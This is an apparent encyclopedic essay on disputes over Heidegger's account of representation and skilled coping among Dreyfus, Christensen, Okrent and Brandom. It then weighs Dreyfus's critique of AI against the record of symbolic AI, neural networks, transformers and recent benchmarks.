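Carleton Christensen argued in the late 1990s that Heidegger kept a place for representation, and that Dreyfus had drawn him into a quarrel between pragmatists and cognitivists that belonged to Dreyfus's time, not Heidegger's. An important sentence for this dispute is in section 69, where Heidegger describes someone planning around something absent, as a carpenter might plan around a saw left at home. He says that such planning does not relate to "mere representations". Dreyfus takes him to be rejecting every mentalistic account of how we refer to objects.

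The sentence more naturally means that the carpenter is thinking about the saw, not an image of it. Husserl, who did not think of mental content as a picture either, would have agreed. Someone could accept everything Heidegger says here and still hold that the carpenter's thought has content that makes it about the saw.

The 1927 lectures are better evidence for Dreyfus. Heidegger warns there against treating intentionality as a relation between two occurrent things or as something subjective in the traditional sense. This is a good reason to think he rejected the self-contained representations that Dreyfus attacks. But Dreyfus allows that people have beliefs and desires when they deliberate, so he needn't disagree much about deliberation with someone who believes in representations but doesn't think they are self-contained.

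Dreyfus's claim that absorbed coping involves no mental content at all is harder to support from the text. The nearest thing in section 16 is Heidegger's remark that being-in-the-world is a "nonthematic" absorption in the uses of things. To understand something nonthematically is to understand it without making it an object of attention. This description fits a carpenter who has no mental content while hammering, but also one who has some and does not attend to it. Christensen therefore seems right that Heidegger does not reject representation as such, but the passage does not show that Heidegger would have found any in smooth hammering.

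### Practice and assertion

In 1999 the American philosopher Robert Brandom asked whether there could be Dasein that used equipment but could not make assertions. He thought Heidegger's answer was no, and he accused Dreyfus, Haugeland and Mark Okrent of a "layer cake" reading, in which skilled dealings with equipment form a bottom layer that could exist alone and statements of fact are an optional layer on top. In *On Layer Cakes*, Okrent accepts the description and defends the reading. He and Dreyfus therefore agree that people can take a thing as a hammer without first judging that it is one, which the coping view requires.

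Okrent begins with what Heidegger means by saying that one way of being depends on another. He borrows a distinction that Brandom illustrates with the word "pleasant". Something can be pleasant even if nobody is around to enjoy it, but nobody could understand what "pleasant" means without understanding pleasure. Okrent takes Heidegger's claims about priority to be about this dependence in understanding. On this reading, when Heidegger says in section 43 that reality depends on Dasein, he means that no one could take anything as real without being able to take something as Dasein, not that stones need people to exist. Heidegger's wording supports this, since he adds in brackets that "the Real" does not depend on us in the way that reality does.

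On this interpretation, dependence can be mutual. Okrent points out that Heidegger does not say whether taking something as Dasein also requires the ability to take something as real. Besides Heidegger's claims of priority, the layer cake requires that people be able to use equipment without being able to make assertions. Section 33 gives this some support, since Heidegger says there that a carpenter can interpret a hammer as too heavy by putting it down "without wasting words". So a person can take a tool as unsuitable without asserting anything on that occasion. But the carpenter can talk, so the example doesn't show whether people who had never talked could have a workshop.

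Okrent and Dreyfus disagree about how people come to take things as occurrent. Okrent thinks this requires making assertions about them. He treats assertions as tools, with correct and incorrect uses in a community, and concludes that only someone who can use tools could encounter anything as occurrent. His evidence is Heidegger's remark that determining things as present-at-hand is "the specialty of assertion". Dreyfus relies more on a change of stance, in which a person stops working and disregards what a hammer, for example, is for. Section 16 of Being and Time slightly favours Dreyfus, because Heidegger says there that pure occurrentness announces itself in a damaged tool and then withdraws, which can happen without anyone asserting anything.

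They also differ over how much of a social world a person needs. In *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux*, Okrent stands by his 1988 claim that Heidegger was philosophically close to the American pragmatists. He describes his two-year-old granddaughter Betsy, who can put blocks into holes of the right shape but can't say what makes a block fit. An iron bar also responds to its surroundings when it meets water vapour. On the view Okrent contrasts with the judgement-based one, Betsy differs from the bar because she sorts the blocks in order to get them through the holes, and she takes them as round or square in light of that purpose.

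Dreyfus would agree that Betsy doesn't need to make judgements, but he requires more than purposes. In 1991 he held that babies do not have Dasein's way of being until they have taken over public skills and roles. Heidegger's examples are closer to Dreyfus's view, because a hammer belongs to a trade with its own standards, while a block and a hole don't require such standards. Okrent also says, in *On Layer Cakes*, that a thing is a hammer because a community treats certain uses of it as correct. But if purposes alone let a child take a block as round, then some ways of taking things as something come before the norms that Dreyfus treats as basic.

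Okrent's "Intending the Intender" (2000) concerns another of Heidegger's claims, that people who deal with things also have some understanding of themselves. This claim is a problem for Dreyfus, who says that in everyday coping there is "awareness but no self-awareness". Yet Dreyfus also quotes a passage from the 1927 lectures in which Heidegger says that Dasein finds itself in the things it tends and is distressed by, and that each of us is what we pursue and care for. A carpenter putting up shelves understands himself as a carpenter through the shelves, without turning his attention to himself. The passage supports denying that the carpenter has to reflect on himself or feel himself causing the hammering, but it counts against saying that he has no awareness of himself at all.

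## What the record of artificial intelligence shows

Dreyfus drew on evidence from computing as well as descriptions of skill and Heidegger's text. If people understand the world through facts and rules, a programmer should be able to give a computer common sense by writing in enough of them. Dreyfus thought that philosophers since Descartes had found it easy to believe understanding works this way because none of them had to write out the facts and rules. AI researchers did try, and by 1991 he was counting their difficulties as a sign that Heidegger was right.

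### Adding uses to things

Heidegger wrote before programmable computers existed, and his target was Descartes, who took the basic things in the world to be pieces of matter with a size, a shape and a position. To explain what a table is, a Cartesian has to add a "value" to the matter, such as being useful for eating at. Dreyfus thinks that a programmer who enters "for eating at" in a database is doing the same thing. Heidegger objects that the label only gives the object one more property, whereas being a table depends on chairs, meals and the people who eat them.

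A cognitivist can agree that one label is too few and reply that the programmer could describe chairs, lamps and tables separately, then add how they relate to one another and finally to human skills and purposes. Dreyfus finds two replies in Heidegger, one of which is an argument from holism. Someone from traditional Japan who had learned only that tables are for eating at could not cope with a Western table, or fully understand a Western story in which tables played their normal part. Each statement the programmer added would hold only if all else were equal, as with the rule about keeping promises, and so would the statements about exceptions.

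The other argument is that a list, however long, cannot capture skills. Dreyfus borrows an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in which people who exchange gifts know how long to wait before giving something back and how different the return gift should be. An anthropologist can invent rules that roughly fit what they do, but Dreyfus thinks their know-how consists of dispositions to respond appropriately, so "there is no body of commonsense knowledge to formalize".

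The argument from skills will not persuade a cognitivist, who thinks that dispositions come from tacit rules. The argument from holism is compatible with such rules, but it shows only that a list of them would be very long and have no obvious end. Dreyfus therefore needed to know what happened when people tried to write one.

### A hammer in a database

Suppose a program has a large store of facts and has to understand a sentence about using a hammer to put up shelves. The store links hammers to nails, walls, houses, wood and iron, but also to doorbells, murder weapons and the strength-testing machines at circuses. A person reading the sentence would never think of the circus, but the program needs some way to leave it out. Dreyfus argues that this puts the programmer in a dilemma. Without information about relevance, the facts are useless. But that information consists of more facts and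 rules, so adding it gives the program more to search, and the program must then work out which of the additions apply.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, met this problem when he worked on programs for understanding stories. He wanted to represent formally how people's reasoning depends on what they are attending to as well as on what they know. His solution was to limit the time the program could spend searching outward from a starting point, hoping it would reach only what mattered. Dreyfus replies that a short search doesn't pick out what is relevant to the situation. The link from hammers to nails matters in a story about shelves, and the link from hammers to murder weapons matters in a story about a body in the workshop, yet a short search from "hammer" would find the same links in both. According to Dreyfus, people don't have this problem because they are always in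 a situation, and what they were just doing has already made them ready for what comes next.

Winograd gave up the approach, and Dreyfus reports that he "lost faith" in AI and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science courses. This is striking testimony from someone who had tried to build AI, but it concerns only one technique. Dreyfus points out that Heidegger wrote, cautiously, that the phenomena "may" get lost in a formal system of relations. He says Heidegger knew he could not prove that formal models must fail, and Dreyfus himself claims only that the cognitivist project looks "highly implausible".

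The dilemma combines a practical problem with a problem of principle. The practical problem is that searching by rules gets slower as facts accumulate, though another way of retrieving them might not. The problem of principle is that adding more meaningless facts does not make them meaningful. If that ruled out every system with meaningless parts, it would rule out brains, since neither a neuron nor a database entry understands what a hammer is for. So the argument can succeed only against particular ways of combining the parts.

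### Heidegger in the laboratory

Dreyfus had been making this case since *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Wrathall and Kelly, in *Existential Phenomenology and Cognitive Science*, identify three assumptions it targets: that the mind works like a digital computer, that programs can at least formalize human thought, and that the human world comes in discrete, explicit pieces. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus recalls that Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a few million facts to be enough. Minsky proposed organizing them into "frames", which list what normally matters in a situation such as a birthday party. Dreyfus answered that a program would need another frame to recognize a situation as a birthday party.

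Winograd took Heidegger in a different direction in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, a Chilean engineer and former government minister. Their idea of "ontological design", which Rousse explains in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), is that people who design tools also design ways of being. They treated language as a way to make requests and promises, not only to pass on information. Their advice could be good even if computers turned out to be intelligent, so this part of Heidegger's influence does not depend on AI failing.

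Some AI researchers tried to build what Dreyfus said was missing. In 1986 he gave a talk at Minsky's old laboratory on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. That year Rodney Brooks, who worked there, described robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal map, which would go out of date whenever something moved. Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him. Dreyfus thought the robots were an important advance but compared them to ants, because they responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn.

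Philip Agre and David Chapman deliberately followed Heidegger. Their program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. It represented roles in the action, such as a block close enough to kick, and treated whatever filled a role in the same way. Dreyfus later admitted that Agre had understood what Heidegger calls the available better than he had. In 1986 Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of things, equipment, whereas Agre treated it as what something is for. By 2007 Dreyfus said that a person absorbed in leaving a room does not experience the door as a door, but only responds to the possibility of going out. He still called Pengi a dead end, because its programmers had fixed in advance everything that could be relevant.

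Dreyfus preferred a model from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognize smells. When a rabbit recognizes a smell, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern, somewhat as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman held that the pattern reflects what the smell has meant to the rabbit, such as food, and that learning a new smell slightly changes all the other patterns. Dreyfus thought a brain like this could respond directly to what was relevant, without searching for it.

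Freeman had simulated his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus did not object. His remaining doubt was about the body. Things matter to us because of our needs, pains, ways of moving and culture, so he thought a program would need "a model of a body very much like ours" to act intelligently in our world, and he saw no chance of that happening.

### What a mind is and what can have one

Okrent had already questioned the step from Heidegger to predictions about machines. In 1996, as Wrathall and Kelly report, he divided the question of whether the mind is a program into two questions, what it is to have a mind and which things could have one. On his interpretation, Heidegger answers only the first. To have thoughts, something must act for ends and use things as they should be used by a community's standards. A program specifies what a machine will do, not what it should do, so having a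 mind cannot simply consist in running a program.

A machine running a program might still have a mind. People sign things by moving pens, even though a description of how the pen moves doesn't explain what makes the result a signature. Similarly, a machine might both follow its program and act as it should. Okrent thought we could find out only by trying to build such a machine.

This objection succeeds against anyone who tries to derive the limits of computers from Heidegger's account of what people are. Dreyfus could answer that his prediction rested on the relevance problem, and that he had called the project implausible rather than impossible. But that would make it a prediction about engineering, which engineers can prove wrong.

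### Two claims about computers

In his chapter on cognitivism, Dreyfus makes the narrow claim that computers programmed with "rules and features" do not have skills. In his introduction he makes a much broader claim, that nobody can spell out our background practices definitely enough for them to be "represented in a computer". The difference hardly mattered while programmers wrote all the rules themselves. It matters now because nobody writes the rules by which a neural network recognizes a hammer. The network is a large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the network's outputs improve.

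Dreyfus knew about this alternative. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes two opposed visions of the computer that went back to the early 1950s. One of its epigraphs says that information is stored everywhere instead of in any particular place. Wrathall and Kelly describe how, by 1996, he was using his account of skill to support neural networks. He added that a network would need a body like ours to recognize the same similarities we do.

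Current language models use a kind of network called a transformer. For each word or piece of a word, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares the query with a similar list, called a key, for each word it can draw on. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then uses the weights to mix information from those words. In "the hammer was too heavy, so she asked for a lighter one", it can give "hammer" a large weight when it processes "one". Training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys, so programmers don't have to specify when hammers are relevant.

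This avoids the computational problem in Dreyfus's dilemma. The amount of computation needed to produce a word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how many facts about hammers were in the training data. Shakeri, who is sympathetic to Heidegger, accepts in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified.

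Dreyfus's narrow claim, that the background cannot be written down as rules and features, has held up, since nobody has produced general common sense that way. His broad claim, that the background cannot be represented at all, is harder to defend. A trained network is a finite list of numbers that can be copied to another machine. If those numbers contain the background, a computer can represent it, even though nobody can read it off as a set of statements.

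### Common sense without a body

Whether they do contain it depends partly on what counts as having the background. Dreyfus's test for the visitor from Japan was coping with tables and understanding stories about them. Current models plainly manage the stories. They can follow one in which a family sits down to dinner and explain the table's role in it. But their competence has been more uneven than is usual for people who know how to use a kitchen. Shakeri cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who in 2025 called models jagged because they could pass doctoral exams and then fail at trivial reasoning.

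Models also do well on questions close to the frame problem, the problem of how a program can tell what has changed after an event and what has stayed the same. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out the state of a scene after a movement. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 94.2% of the questions about spatial relations correctly, against 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets. People did worse when the movement changed the answer than when it didn't. In Dreyfus's terms, they were detached observers of pictures, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how they would manage in a workshop.

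Physical action is harder for the models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has begun testing it by giving language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic found that success depends heavily on how a model is connected to a robot. Models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Newer models are also substantially better at adjusting their strategies.

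These results give Dreyfus some support, because bodily skill has proved harder to get from language than a cognitivist would, in his view, predict. But they also count against his claim that deliberation depends on coping. A language model can plan a set of shelves even though it has never stood at a workbench. A defender of Dreyfus might reply that this isn't real deliberation, or that the model's ability comes from people who could cope, since they wrote the text it was trained on. The second reply explains where the ability came from, but it also implies that a system can acquire it without a body like ours.

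### Moving the objection to care

Some Heideggerians now accept that AI systems perform well but object that they don't care. Shakeri argues that a transformer calculates relevance without caring about anything, because it has no death to face and nothing at stake. Rousse quotes Haugeland's remark from 1979 that "computers don't give a damn". But caring was supposed to help explain how people pick out what is relevant. If a system can do this without caring, the relevance problem no longer gives us a reason to think that intelligence requires care, though care may still matter for what makes a life worth living, which is Rousse's concern.

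Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, try to keep the link with performance. They compare the relations among words in a transformer to Heidegger's web of significance, but call them "flat" because they lack time, mood and care. For example, a model may accept and elaborate on a prompt that says Aristotle learned from Galileo, although Aristotle lived many centuries earlier. They acknowledge that the best models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that further training only masks the flatness. Performance cannot test the theory if errors count as confirmation and correct answers are attributed to masking. They also say that a transformer has no way to decline to answer, but although it has to produce words, it can produce "I don't know".

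### What the successes count for

If AI's failures made Heidegger's view more likely, its successes should make it less likely, provided they are results of the same test. For the narrow claim they are not, because researchers tested whether hand-written rules could produce common sense, and neural networks have not changed that result. But Dreyfus drew a wider conclusion from it, that one apparently cannot build up a world "out of meaningless elements". The numbers in a neural network are as meaningless as anything in Winograd's database, so the success of networks is evidence against that conclusion and the broad claim that went with it. As late as 2018, Coeckelbergh, in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, called Dreyfus's arguments against human-like general AI "still highly relevant". That is now hard to say of the arguments that predicted what machines would be unable to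 do.

Dreyfus's defenders can answer that the method that won, neural networks, was the one he favoured. Networks learn from a huge number of cases, as children learn how far apart to stand, and no one has to state what they have learned. This supports him on one important point, that training can produce orderly behaviour without anyone supplying the rules. Theoretical holists inferred that skills must follow tacit rules because they could not see what else would produce such behaviour.

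But Dreyfus wanted both learning without stated rules and action without representations, and the first does not guarantee the second. Training may itself give a network internal features that stand for things. The best models also write explicit representations for their own use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model handled unfamiliar games by keeping notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a notation it had made up. Dreyfus could compare the model to a beginner, who needs rules until practice makes them unnecessary. In 2007, however, he said that representations of any sort were part of the frame problem, and here they seem to help a system cope with a new situation. Coeckelbergh distinguishes Dreyfus's strong view, that experts use no rules, from a weaker view, that they use both rules and implicit knowledge, depending on the situation. These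 systems seem to fit the weaker view better.

Neural networks may also be a poor guide to people. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with human answers in experiments from 100 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, matched human answers least well in physical reasoning, where the average R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. The models did not seem to differ from people because they were better at the tasks. So even if a network can use a hammer without following rules, a carpenter may do it differently.
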